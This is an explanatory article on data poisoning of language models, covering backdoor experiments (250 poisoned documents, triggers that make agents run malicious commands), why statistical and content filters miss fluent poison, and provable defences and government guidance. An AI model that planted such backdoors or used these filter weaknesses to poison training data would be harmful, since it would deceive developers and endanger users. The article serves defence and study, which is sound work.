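The attacks on spam filters needed 3 per cent of the training data, which would be 7.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for a language model trained on 260 billion. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor at every model size they tested. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison than small ones.

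### The 250-document experiment

A team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training data. The documents planted a backdoor that made a model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

The table covers the main runs, which used 20 tokens per parameter (an adjustable number in a model). The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total.

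| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in the 250 documents | Backdoor worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | Yes |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | Yes |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | Yes |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | Yes |

The attack failed at every model size when it used 100 poisoned documents. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but attacking it took no more poisoned documents. This is probably because larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution.

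The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other tests. In one, the team trained an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The result for Llama hardly changed when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

These are simple behaviours in models much smaller than today's largest, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the full training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic's account of the study says an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen text into the dataset, rather than writing enough of it. Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker must plant the poisoned text before the developer inspects the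 data and the model.

### Why a comparison of shares misses 250 documents

Suppose a batch contains a million documents, 10 per cent of them about medicine. If 250 poisoned medical documents replace documents on other subjects, the medical share rises to 10.025 per cent. Chance alone moves a share of this size by a typical amount of

√(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 1,000,000) = 0.0003, or 0.03 percentage points.

The poison therefore shifts the share by less than ordinary random variation does. It is even harder to detect by comparing the batch with an earlier one of the same size, because both shares vary and typically differ by 0.042 points. A test at the 1 per cent level would flag about 2.4 per cent of poisoned batches, compared with 1 per cent of clean ones. The population stability index would be about 0.0000007, far below the usual threshold of 0.1.

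For k poisoned documents in a batch of n, and a category with a normal share of p, the size of the shift relative to sampling error is:

k ÷ √(n × p × (1 − p))

The table applies this to 250 documents and a 10 per cent share.

| Documents in the batch | Largest shift (points) | Sampling error (points) | Shift ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 8.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.25 | 0.095 | 2.6 |
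| 1,000,000 | 0.025 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00025 | 0.003 | 0.083 |

Collecting more data makes this poison harder to detect. As with the spam, splitting the data by source helps only if the poison comes from a few sources, such as one supplier that sends all 250 poisoned documents in a delivery of 10,000.

A small amount of poison is also easier to detect in a rare category. If only ten documents in a million normally contain a certain phrase, another 250 would stand out. But the developer would have to count that phrase, and any large batch of new text contains many phrases that have suddenly become common, such as the name of a new product.

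### Checking documents one at a time

A check of individual documents doesn't depend on the size of the batch, and it doesn't have to catch every poisoned document. If a filter removed 60 per cent of the 250 poisoned documents, 100 would remain, and the attack with 100 failed in the experiment. If there were 2,500, the filter would have to remove 96 per cent to leave 100.

Wrongly rejecting a document matters less than wrongly rejecting a supplier. A filter that wrongly rejected 1 per cent of a million documents would discard 10,000 unpoisoned ones, but most developers could do without them if they were representative of the rest. They might instead include a disproportionate share of poetry, dialect and computer code.

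A study of a different kind of poison suggests that gibberish is an easy target for such a filter. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) designed a poison to help a dataset's owner prove that somebody else had trained on it. Models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters learned from it to give a secret response to a secret prompt. Neither the prompt nor the response appeared in the training data, so a developer who searched for them would have found nothing.

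The poison made up less than 0.005 per cent of the tokens, or fewer than 500,000 in runs of five to ten billion. That is similar to the amount in Souly's 250 documents. Scores on standard benchmarks did not noticeably change. For the largest model, the probability of getting the secret responses right by chance was about 1 in 10⁵⁵.

But the poisoned text was an undisguised jumble of unrelated words, and a standard Nvidia quality classifier caught all of it. The team also judged that a filter based on how predictable the text was to another language model would have removed it. They do not report how much ordinary text either filter would have rejected.

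Fluent poison is much harder to filter than gibberish. Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite web pages paragraph by paragraph, as some developers do to improve their data. Only 1.2 per cent of the gibberish poison survived, compared with 65.3 per cent of false or biased claims, such as that one car maker was better than another. Ordinary quality filters passed 5.5 per cent of pages with poisoned comments, close to the 7.2 per cent they passed with the original comments.

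*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* reports a similar weakness in a smaller dataset. It tested three anomaly detectors and a language model judge on a mix of 100 natural-looking poisoned examples and 5,040 honest ones, and most configurations detected none of the poison.

Checking every document can be affordable. Anthropic used a small classifier to scan an entire pretraining corpus for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifier scored 0.94 on a measure that combines missed items and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. A much larger model scored 0.96 but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. But these classifiers were used to find a known type of content, and a developer rarely knows what a poisoner wants.

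### Whether the poison survives later training

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant through post-training, which includes fine-tuning it on good answers and rewarding preferred behaviour. Post-training data is usually cleaner than web text, and training on it might remove a backdoor.

In an experiment reported in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor in a model by poisoning 2 per cent of the fine-tuning examples that teach it to refuse harmful requests. When triggered, the attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. A later round of training on clean human preference data deactivated the backdoor.

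A backdoor planted during pretraining proved more durable. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to train them as agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent run a malicious command when a trigger appeared.

The table gives the share of prompts on which the finished agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries, when 0.1 per cent of its pretraining tokens were poisoned. One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was a kind of text that could occur naturally in a user's request.

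| Parameters | Rare trigger | Ordinary-looking trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, as is usual with backdoors. In this corpus, 0.1 per cent was about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in Souly's experiment. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the largest agent ran the command on only 1.4 per cent of prompts. That result comes from a single training run with the rare trigger, the weaker of the two triggers. It shows that a trace of the backdoor can survive, but it would be wrong to assume that 250 documents can plant any behaviour in a finished product.

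A larger model doesn't always help the attacker either. Graf and colleagues tested poison that made a model prefer one company to its rival. At 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1 per cent of the tokens raised the raw model's preference by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning. The smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points. The two experiments differ in the planted behaviour, the wording of the poison and the training, any of which could explain the contrast.

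Testing the finished model is not yet a reliable fallback. Reese and colleagues describe detecting backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search for a trigger. They recommend combining careful data sourcing with checks on models and continuous monitoring.

### Phantom Transfer: poison without suspicious examples

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough to inspect much more thoroughly than web text, and many now consist of answers written by another model. In *Phantom Transfer*, published in February 2026, Draganov and colleagues tested how much inspection helps. Their poison made models favour one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The poisoned examples looked like ordinary short answers to everyday questions and did not openly mention the target.

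The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 on the data. They then asked 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite religion" and counted how often the model named the target. Models fine-tuned on clean data almost never named it.

The 11 defences included counting unusual words, asking a language model to judge each example, and having another model paraphrase every answer. In the "informed" versions, the defender knew the target and how the attack worked. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target after each defence. The first row is a control in which a tenth of the examples were removed at random.

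| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 64% | 80% | 33% | 50% |
| Word counts | 74% | 86% | 10% | 54% |
| Word counts, informed | 80% | 88% | 20% | 52% |
| Model as judge | 74% | 74% | 31% | 58% |
| Model as judge, informed | 66% | 64% | 22% | 56% |
| Paraphrasing | 44% | 60% | 8% | 44% |

Paraphrasing was the most effective defence, but only the attack in favour of Stalin came close to failing. The word counts and judges flagged at most 5.8 per cent of the poisoned examples, about the rate at which they flagged clean ones. The word counts and the uninformed judge both caught every example of an older attack that used a conspicuous trigger word, so the defences were not simply badly built.

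Five more defences did little better on GPT-4.1 Mini. One was a classifier trained on samples of the poison, which a real defender would not have. It stopped the Stalin attack completely, but the model still named the other targets 34 to 56 per cent of the time.

Questioning the finished models worked better. A judge found something odd in the answers of every model trained on the ordinary version of the poison, compared with 30 per cent for a clean model. The judge did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

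Unlike Souly's poison, this kind is not scarce. In the main tests every example in the dataset was poisoned, so all the examples left after a filter removed 5 per cent were still poisoned. The Draganov team also found that success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, not the number. 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 were as potent as 4,000 out of 10,000.

The two attacks therefore call for different limits on sources. If a developer drew equally on 200 suppliers, one supplier's phantom poison would make up 0.5 per cent of the data and would probably have little effect. The same limit would not stop a supplier from contributing 250 poisoned documents to a large corpus. A developer who fine-tunes on a single dataset downloaded from the web has no other data to dilute the poison, so the safety of the data depends on the source's trustworthiness.

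### What the name of the generating model reveals

*Phantom Transfer* builds on an effect called subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output never mentions it. In the original experiments, the effect nearly vanished when the two models came from different families. So a developer could have relied on a simple provenance rule, refusing synthetic data from any model in the same family as the one being trained.

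That rule would not have stopped this attack. Data written by Google's Gemma 3 changed OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the poison also worked on models from several other developers. The generator still made some difference, since GPT-4.1 failed to produce effective pro-Stalin data, perhaps because it would not adopt that attitude. But Gemma 3 wrote both the poisoned data and the clean comparison data, so the label "generated by Gemma 3" would be accurate for both.

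A useful record would also have to show who ran the model and with what instructions, and the developer would have to trust whoever supplied the record. The safest course may be to keep a supplier's questions and generate the answers in-house. This would discard any poison in the answers but not in the questions. Draganov and colleagues did not test this approach.

Researchers still disagree about how general the underlying effect is. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the effect but finds it large in Qwen, smaller in Gemma and essentially absent in Ministral. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. If so, a developer might avoid the problem by using a different fine-tuning method.

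Other work is less reassuring. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) notes that the text in earlier experiments by Draganov and colleagues still had some association with the target, which might help a detector. In its own experiments, faithful paraphrases passed on a trait with no trace of it in the keywords, even when the text expressed the opposite sentiment.

Comparing sources may help when reading them does not. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method by Narang and colleagues for a developer who has several datasets for the same task. If only a minority of the datasets carry a hidden trait, the method keeps that trait from showing in the model's answers. Several other preventive methods require the developer to know the trait in advance.

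### Sorting a corpus by who can write to it

When neither statistics nor inspection reveals the poison, a developer can still assess how easily an outsider could have put it there. Alber, Yang and colleagues did this in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study that sorted the parts of a training corpus by whether outsiders can add text to them. A web crawl, for instance, includes pages that anyone can publish, whereas editors control what enters an archive of medical journals.

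Such a label identifies a risk before anyone exploits it, but it doesn't show whether a particular document is true, since an editor can approve a bad paper.

The team then simulated an attack by adding false medical information to a popular training dataset. Even a small amount produced models that could endanger patients, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US government health agency. AMPLYFI (2025), a market-intelligence company, puts the amount at 0.001 per cent of the training data. That is only ten tokens in every million, though about six times the smallest share in Souly's experiment.

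The harm here occurs without a trigger, so a test with the right medical questions could reveal it, but conventional benchmarks may not include those questions. One proposed safeguard checks a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drug treats which disease.

Eric Oermann, the neurosurgeon who leads the research, told NYU Langone, the team's hospital, that relying on unverified data exposes models to poor or inaccurate information as well as deliberate poisoning. Restricting medical text to controlled sources would reduce both risks, but it would also exclude patients' own accounts of their illnesses.

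Openness can differ from page to page within a site. In a sample of about 373,000 web pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that roughly 23 per cent let people comment without an account. They suggest giving such pages less weight, or filtering comments separately from the main text. They also propose comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating new comments as higher risk, though this would flag every honest new comment too. They did not test these measures.

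### What Anthropic reports about its sources

Public reports reveal little about how a frontier developer applies such labels. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 by broad type: public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, possibly with some user data. It also mentions several cleaning and filtering methods, including removing duplicates. An outsider cannot tell from these categories how many sources Anthropic considers trusted or what it does with unknown ones.

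Anthropic's crawlers collected data from March 2024 to July 2026, according to the summary of training content for Claude Opus 5 that the company published in August (Anthropic, 2026). The summary's entry for the most relevant domains begins with kinds of content instead. Some of the domains will have changed owners over more than two years of crawling.

Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists poisoning the training data of future models among the ways an Anthropic model might cause harm. Web labels don't cover text that a developer's own models produce. If the developer trains on that text, the poison could come from the source with the best-documented origin.

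People hired to write or rate answers are another source of training data. Souly and colleagues point out that attackers might infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, though researchers have studied this less than attacks through the web. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted about 50,000 contractors with access to its models. According to the Anthropic report it describes, many vendors' screening could not have stopped even a fairly basic threat actor. That report is about misuse, not poisoning, but a developer who labels contractors' data as trusted relies on the same kind of vetting.

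## What can be proved when most sources are honest

A theorem about a defence can cover every possible attack, as long as its assumptions hold, while experiments cover only the attacks that somebody tried. Several theorems bound the harm that a dishonest minority of sources can do, provided the developer tracks which source sent each record.

### The limit for a dishonest minority

*Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) starts with the example of a phone keyboard that suggests the next word. The developer wants to know how often each word follows a given phrase. No one person types enough to estimate this, so the developer has to combine data from many people, some of whom may want to embarrass the company.

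In the simplest version, each source sends a batch of k records. Honest sources draw their records independently from one distribution. A share a of the sources may send anything, even after seeing all the honest data. The error is the sum, over all categories, of the gaps between the estimated and true shares. Qiao and Valiant proved that no method can reliably achieve an error below

a ÷ √(2k)

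however many sources there are. With a = 0.1 and k = 10,000, this is about 0.0007. They also found a method whose error is at most a constant times a ÷ √k, or 0.001 in this example, but their proof covers it only when a is below 1/900. A developer who ignored which source sent each record could not guarantee an error below 0.1.

Suppose a word's true share is 20 per cent. In an honest batch of 10,000 records, the share typically differs from this by 0.4 percentage points through chance. If a source reports 40 per cent, the difference is 50 times as large, so the developer can discard that source. A source reporting 20.8 per cent would pass, but even if a tenth of all sources did this, the average would rise by only 0.08 points. Shares vary less in larger batches, so an attacker can shift them less without being detected.

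Some error always remains, because honest batches look almost the same whether the true share is 20 or 20.07 per cent, and attackers can choose their own batches to make the whole collection look identical in both cases. If they control half the sources, they can pose as an honest group with a completely different distribution, and nobody can tell which half is honest.

The formula leaves out ordinary sampling error, which may be larger. With 200 sources and 1,000 possible words, that error would be about 0.02.

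### Faster methods

Qiao and Valiant's methods were too slow for most uses. Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, found a method that runs in a fraction of a second on simulated data. It looks for groups of categories in which some batches lie far from the median batch, then deletes batches at random, favouring the most distant. Each deleted batch has at least a 95 per cent chance of being dishonest. In simulations with up to 49 per cent dishonest batches, the method did nearly as well as one given a list of the dishonest batches.

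The proof guarantees much less accuracy than the simulations suggest. When a is no more than 0.4, it guarantees an error of at most 100 × a × √(log(1/a) ÷ k). For a = 0.1 and k = 10,000, this limit is 0.15, hardly better than pooling all the data, where dishonest sources can cause an error of at most 0.2.

Chen, Li and Moitra (2019) independently developed another method in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, and *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) presents a faster one. In *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy*, Kamath, Majid and colleagues (2026) combined this protection with privacy for each contributor. They also proved that a broad class of efficient methods cannot avoid the extra factor of √log(1/a), which is only about 1.5 when a is 0.1.

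Ng, Berrett and Yu (2026), in *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination*, studied sources that send batches of different sizes under different privacy rules. They found that when estimating the average of data that follows a bell curve, one group of similar batches largely determines the achievable accuracy, so a developer can sometimes discard most of the data and lose little accuracy. Attackers can cause larger errors when the data has more extreme values. If the developer can assume only that the variance is finite, the error from dishonest sources is of order √(a ÷ k), or 0.003 in the running example.

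### Weighting sources by their distance from trusted data

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, give each source a weight instead of admitting or rejecting it. The developer needs a small trusted dataset and measures each source's discrepancy from it. This is the largest gap between a model's average error on the source's data and its average error on the trusted data, for any model of the chosen type. The method then picks the weights w, which add up to 1, that minimise

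sum of (w × discrepancy) + λ × √(sum of (w² ÷ number of records))

The first term favours sources that resemble the trusted data, and the second favours using as many records as possible. The developer chooses λ, which sets the balance between the two terms, by testing on the trusted data. Suppose two sources each send 10,000 records, with discrepancies of 0.02 and 0.10. If λ is 8 or less, the first source gets all the weight. If λ is 10, the weights are 84 and 16 per cent, and if λ is 100, they are 53 and 47 per cent.

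Konstantinov and Lampert first tested the method on Amazon reviews of 957 products. For each product, it learned to tell positive from negative reviews using 100 trusted reviews of that product and 100 reviews of each other product. It misclassified 28.9 per cent of reviews, compared with 30.1 per cent for a model trained on the trusted reviews alone and 31.2 per cent for one trained on all the reviews with equal weight.

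The second test used 60 sets of 500 animal pictures, and one of the sets was trusted. The researchers damaged some of the other 59 in six ways, such as blurring the pictures or shuffling the labels. They ran 510 comparisons at each level of damage, and the table shows how many the weighted method clearly won.

| Damaged sources | Wins against trusted data alone | Wins against all data equally |
|---|---|---|
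| 10 of 59 | 505 | 115 |
| 30 of 59 | 487 | 370 |
| 50 of 59 | 442 | 468 |
| 59 of 59 | 0 | 484 |

The method never did clearly worse than either alternative. It also worked when most sources were bad, because the trusted data shows which group to believe. But the bad sources were corrupted in crude ways, and no attacker tried to keep the discrepancy low.

### Comparing sources with one another

*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) removes the need for trusted data by assuming that fewer than half the sources are dishonest. The method keeps a source if its discrepancy from at least half of the others is small. Any source it keeps must therefore resemble at least one honest source, so training on it does little harm.

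If a tenth of 200 sources are dishonest and each source sends 10,000 records, the extra error is of order 0.0017. An honest source that trained only on its own data would have an error of order 0.01, so it gains by sharing even when some of its partners are malicious. But these figures omit constants and logarithms. With the constants in the proof, the guarantee at 95 per cent confidence is no better than 0.046.

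Konstantinov and colleagues also proved that merging all the data can fail no matter how much there is. For any method that ignores which source the data came from, some attack has a more than 5 per cent chance of causing an error above a ÷ (8 × (1 − a)), or 0.014 here. Adding sources does not remove the harm unless each source also sends more data.

Their filter has a weakness when the data has many features. Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026), in *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, studied methods that give each source a single score and drop the worst sources. They proved that an attack on these methods can cause an error of order a × √(d ÷ k), where d is the number of features, although an error of order a ÷ √k is achievable in principle. With 100 features, the first error is ten times as large as the second.

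A dishonest source can put its whole distance from the average into a single feature and still get an ordinary score, as in the spam attack by Koh and colleagues. Tian and colleagues' filter avoids the extra factor in many cases by examining how the sources vary together.

Even the best comparison of sources may not replace knowing where the data came from. *When More Data Doesn't Help* (2026) proves that a learner who knows which datasets are good can sometimes learn faster than any method that has only the data.

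Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, show how a developer could use such knowledge. In their model, the developer knows roughly how likely each record is to be corrupt, perhaps from past performance. To estimate an average of bounded data, the developer can choose a cut-off t and use only records whose risk is at most t. The squared error is then proportional to

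1 ÷ (number of records used) + t²

Suppose trusted records have a 1 per cent risk and 90,000 records from unknown sources have a 10 per cent risk. With 10,000 trusted records, the formula gives 0.0002 for the trusted data alone and 0.01 for all the records together, so the developer should leave out the unknown sources. They are worth including only if the developer has fewer than about 100 trusted records.

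### Honest sources that differ

Real sources rarely share one distribution. Qiao and Valiant allow for this with a term η, the largest share of an honest source's records that would have to change category to match the target distribution. The lowest achievable error is 2η + a ÷ √(2k). If η is 2.5 per cent, this is about 0.051, nearly all of it from differences among honest sources, which larger batches do not reduce. For a firm that buys data from both a children's hospital and one for the elderly, η could be far higher.

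The records in a batch must also be independent. If a camera sends 10,000 pictures of the same 100 vehicles, k is effectively closer to 100, and a ÷ √k rises from 0.001 to 0.01.

### The price of a fake account

The share a is a fraction of accounts, not of the people behind them. If 180 honest suppliers share a platform with an attacker, 20 fake accounts give the attacker a tenth of the sources, and 180 give them half, at which point no method without trusted data can protect the developer. Those 180 accounts would cost $180 at a dollar each, or $900,000 if each had to pass identity checks that cost an attacker $5,000 to fool. The assumption of an honest majority therefore depends on the price of an account, which appears in none of the formulas. Raising that price also keeps out some small honest suppliers.

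In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) argue against counting poisoned records partly because an attacker who can pose as many users, or keep posting online, may exceed any limit the developer assumed.

### Why the limits do not cover backdoors

The theorems so far limit errors in estimated distributions, averages or fitted models. These errors are useful measures if harm grows with statistical distance, but a backdoor can do great harm while barely changing them. A model whose average error is within 0.001 of the best possible could still get every triggered input wrong if triggers appear in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary inputs. An attacker can choose a trigger that never appears in ordinary inputs.

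In Souly's experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough for a backdoor. Replacing 250 documents in a corpus of a million with poisoned ones would change the distribution by 0.0005, which is less than the 0.0007 that no method can reliably rule out when a = 0.1 and k = 10,000. Konstantinov and Lampert's discrepancy is also insensitive to small amounts of poisoning. If errors count as 0 or 1, altering 50 of a source's 10,000 records changes its discrepancy by at most 0.005.

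Tests designed for backdoors also have limits. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) excludes the case in which clean and poisoned data follow the same distribution, because detection would then be impossible. Esfandiari and colleagues acknowledge that their detection theorem does not rule out such poison.

### Guarantees based on dates

Wang and Feizi's guarantee applies to one input at a time, so it can cover an input that contains a trigger. It also holds for any number of poisoned records or fake accounts. It depends instead on when the attack took place:

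- Earliness is the time from the first poisoned record to the end of data collection.
- Duration is the time from the first poisoned record to the last.

The developer trains a separate model on each month's data and takes a majority vote of the latest 24 models. Suppose 18 of them classify a headline as "travel" and the six oldest classify it as "food". An attack that began in the last five months could have changed at most five votes, so "travel" would have won by at least 13 to 11 without the attack. The developer can do this calculation for every prediction, even if the data may already be poisoned.

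Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 HuffPost headlines in 41 categories. They report that a sizeable share of predictions were provably safe from attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months.

Each model should cover a short period, because if every model learned from 12 months of data, one poisoned month would affect 12 models. But a month of data may be too little, and old models become outdated. Training on the latest 12 months instead of only the latest month raised accuracy on travel headlines from 52 to 62 per cent but cut it on world news from 59 to 26 per cent. The method suits small classifiers better than large language models, which nobody could train from scratch on each month's data.

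The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who has been active for most of the two years. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) analyses such persistent attackers for models that learn one task after another and can't return to earlier data. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) notes that the attacker in Wang and Feizi's model poisons stored data all at once, and studies attackers who adapt as a model learns.

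Finally, the attacker must not be able to forge the dates. HuffPost controls its own publication dates, but the owner of a website can put any date on a page, and the buyer of an expired domain can serve new pictures at old addresses. The date the developer first downloaded that exact file is safer, because the attacker cannot backdate it.

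## Security agencies' advice and China's source test

A developer who relies on download dates needs a record that nobody can change unnoticed. *AI Data Security* (May 2025) recommends keeping one. It is joint advice from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity centres of Australia, New Zealand and the UK, written mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as defence contractors, government departments and operators of power or water systems.

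The agencies offer advice but set no numerical limits. China's rules for generative AI services bar developers from training on a source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or harmful.

### Signed records and certificates

The agencies advise developers to use only authoritative sources where possible and to log the path that data takes through their systems. They recommend keeping the log in a cryptographically signed database that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. Whoever revises the data signs the revision, and a lasting change to a picture, such as cropping it, is recorded as a new entry. The developer verifies the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the developer stops the run and audits the whole database.

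These records, together with hashes of the data, expose tampering after the data arrives, including tampering by employees, and help trace bad data to its source. They don't show whether the data was harmless when it arrived, so the agencies want suppliers to certify that their datasets contain no known compromised material. This certification covers only known problems, so a supplier can honestly certify poisoned data if it never detected the poisoning.

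The agencies' advice on statistical checks is much less specific. They advise developers to use anomaly detection to remove suspicious items, clean the data again before every run that changes the model, and compare the distributions of the training and test data. They name no measure, threshold or acceptable rate of false alarms, and they concede that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for filtering web-scale data. A developer could follow this advice using any of the five outlier filters that Koh and colleagues defeated.

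The agencies' suggestion to add clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, so that the model "forgets" it, already looks doubtful for language models. Extra clean data gave no such protection in the backdoor experiments that Souly and colleagues published later in 2025.

### Agreement among websites

The agencies call decisions about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient" for data crawled from the web. A crawled page usually has no curator to catch malicious edits, so the agencies prefer a rule that Carlini and colleagues suggested, which accepts a picture and its caption only if many websites carry the pair.

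Requiring a claim to appear on several websites makes poisoning more expensive only if the websites are independent. Suppose a developer accepts any claim that appears on 20 domains. The Pravda network has more than 190 sites, so its claims would pass unless the developer recognised the sites as a single source. At $10 a domain, a new attacker could meet the requirement for $200. The rule would also reject a local newspaper's exclusive story because it appears on only one site, even though rare information is often what makes a new source worth adding.

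It also complicates another of the agencies' recommendations, removing duplicates. A developer who deletes repeated items can no longer tell how many sites carried them, so the developer has to count the sites first.

The agencies advise organisations that cannot properly check web-crawled data to avoid using it until there are better ways to establish trust. A hospital training a small classifier could follow that advice, but a developer of a general language model would have to give up much of its training data.

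### Gradual and abrupt change

The agencies also offer a rule of thumb for telling drift from poisoning. A slow change in a system's data or performance is more likely to come from drift, and an abrupt, dramatic change from an attack, because attackers often want quick and significant results.

The rule helps developers decide what to investigate first. Someone who hijacks a supplier's account may start sending very different data the same day, and a developer who holds back that batch prevents the damage. Holding it back also makes sense if the cause turns out to be a broken sensor, because that data is unfit for training too.

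The rule is weaker as a way to diagnose the cause of a change. If the firm's 200 suppliers produce 24 abrupt changes a year by replacing equipment or updating software, and an attacker produces one more, only one abrupt change in 25 is an attack. The agencies' own examples of drift include a switch from miles to kilometres and a company merger, both of which can change data overnight. The software faults that Tu and colleagues collected, such as the switch from days to hours at Google, were also abrupt and accidental.

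The assumption that gradual change is innocent is more dangerous. In the traffic experiments, an attacker who added a little more junk each week trained a network monitor to accept it. An attacker can choose how fast to change the data, and can learn from the guidance that gradual change will arouse less suspicion.

The agencies advise developers to address drift by retraining regularly on the latest data to keep the model current. If the slow change is poison, this could make matters worse, because the attacker needs developers to train on the poisoned data. Some poison, such as 250 documents in a corpus of a million, may cause no visible change, slow or fast.

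A safer version of the rule would use the speed of a change only to decide which changes to investigate first. A large change, however gradual, would need an explanation from outside the data, such as a new scanner or a change of season.

### The 2026 guidance on quarantine

The agencies do not seem to have revised the May 2025 document. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published separate guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The revised version does not repeat the rule about gradual and abrupt change.

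A summary of the revision, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists quarantining and testing data among the main additions. The guidance advises developers to keep outside data on isolated machines, scan it automatically for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks, and move it to their internal systems only after it passes. It sets no pass mark beyond "a base level of security".

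A developer can quarantine data from unknown sources while reviewers examine it. But the same guidance recommends avoiding unknown sources altogether, as a simple and effective way to reduce the risk of poisoning.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners are clearer than the 2025 paper about the limits of two checks. They note that a hash does not reveal changes made before the source published the data. They also warn that comparing a model's live results with historical data is worthless if the historical data was poisoned. In their view, prevention often works better than detection with data.

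### China's 5 per cent rule

China's rule first took effect as part of the process by which companies file their AI services with the authorities. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national committee on cybersecurity standards, tells companies how to assess a service and report the results. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed on 1 November 2025. This is the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). It keeps the 5 per cent rule and sets out these steps:

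1. Before collecting from a source, test a random sample of its content. If more than 5 per cent is illegal or harmful, do not collect from it.
2. After collecting, test a random sample of what came from each source. If more than 5 per cent is illegal or harmful, do not train on that source's data.
3. Filter all the remaining data, for example with keywords, classifiers and manual spot checks.

A source can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset. The second test is useful because a source's content may have changed since the first, for instance if a domain has a new owner. The standard also treats a list of links as data the company collected itself, so a company that downloads pictures from such a list must keep records of the collection. Assessors look in these records for details such as the time and source of each item.

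Another rule requires a company that needs data from outside mainland China to combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio.

Neither document sets a sample size for judging a single source, though sample size strongly affects how often the test gives the wrong result. If a company tests 100 items from each source, a source with 8 per cent bad content would pass about 18 per cent of the time, and one with 3 per cent would fail about 8 per cent of the time. With 1,000 items, each mistake would happen less than once in 1,000 tests.

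### What counts as bad content

The rule mainly serves to control content. The standard lists 29 kinds of illegal or harmful content in four groups: violations of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations and violations of other people's rights. The first group includes inciting separatism, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading false and harmful information.

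Some poison, such as fabricated news, would fall under these headings, but a harmless-looking sentence that plants a backdoor would not. Neither would the ordinary short answers in *Phantom Transfer*. An accurate foreign news site could fail the test because of its political reporting, so failing is not necessarily a reason for a developer to suspect a source of poisoning.

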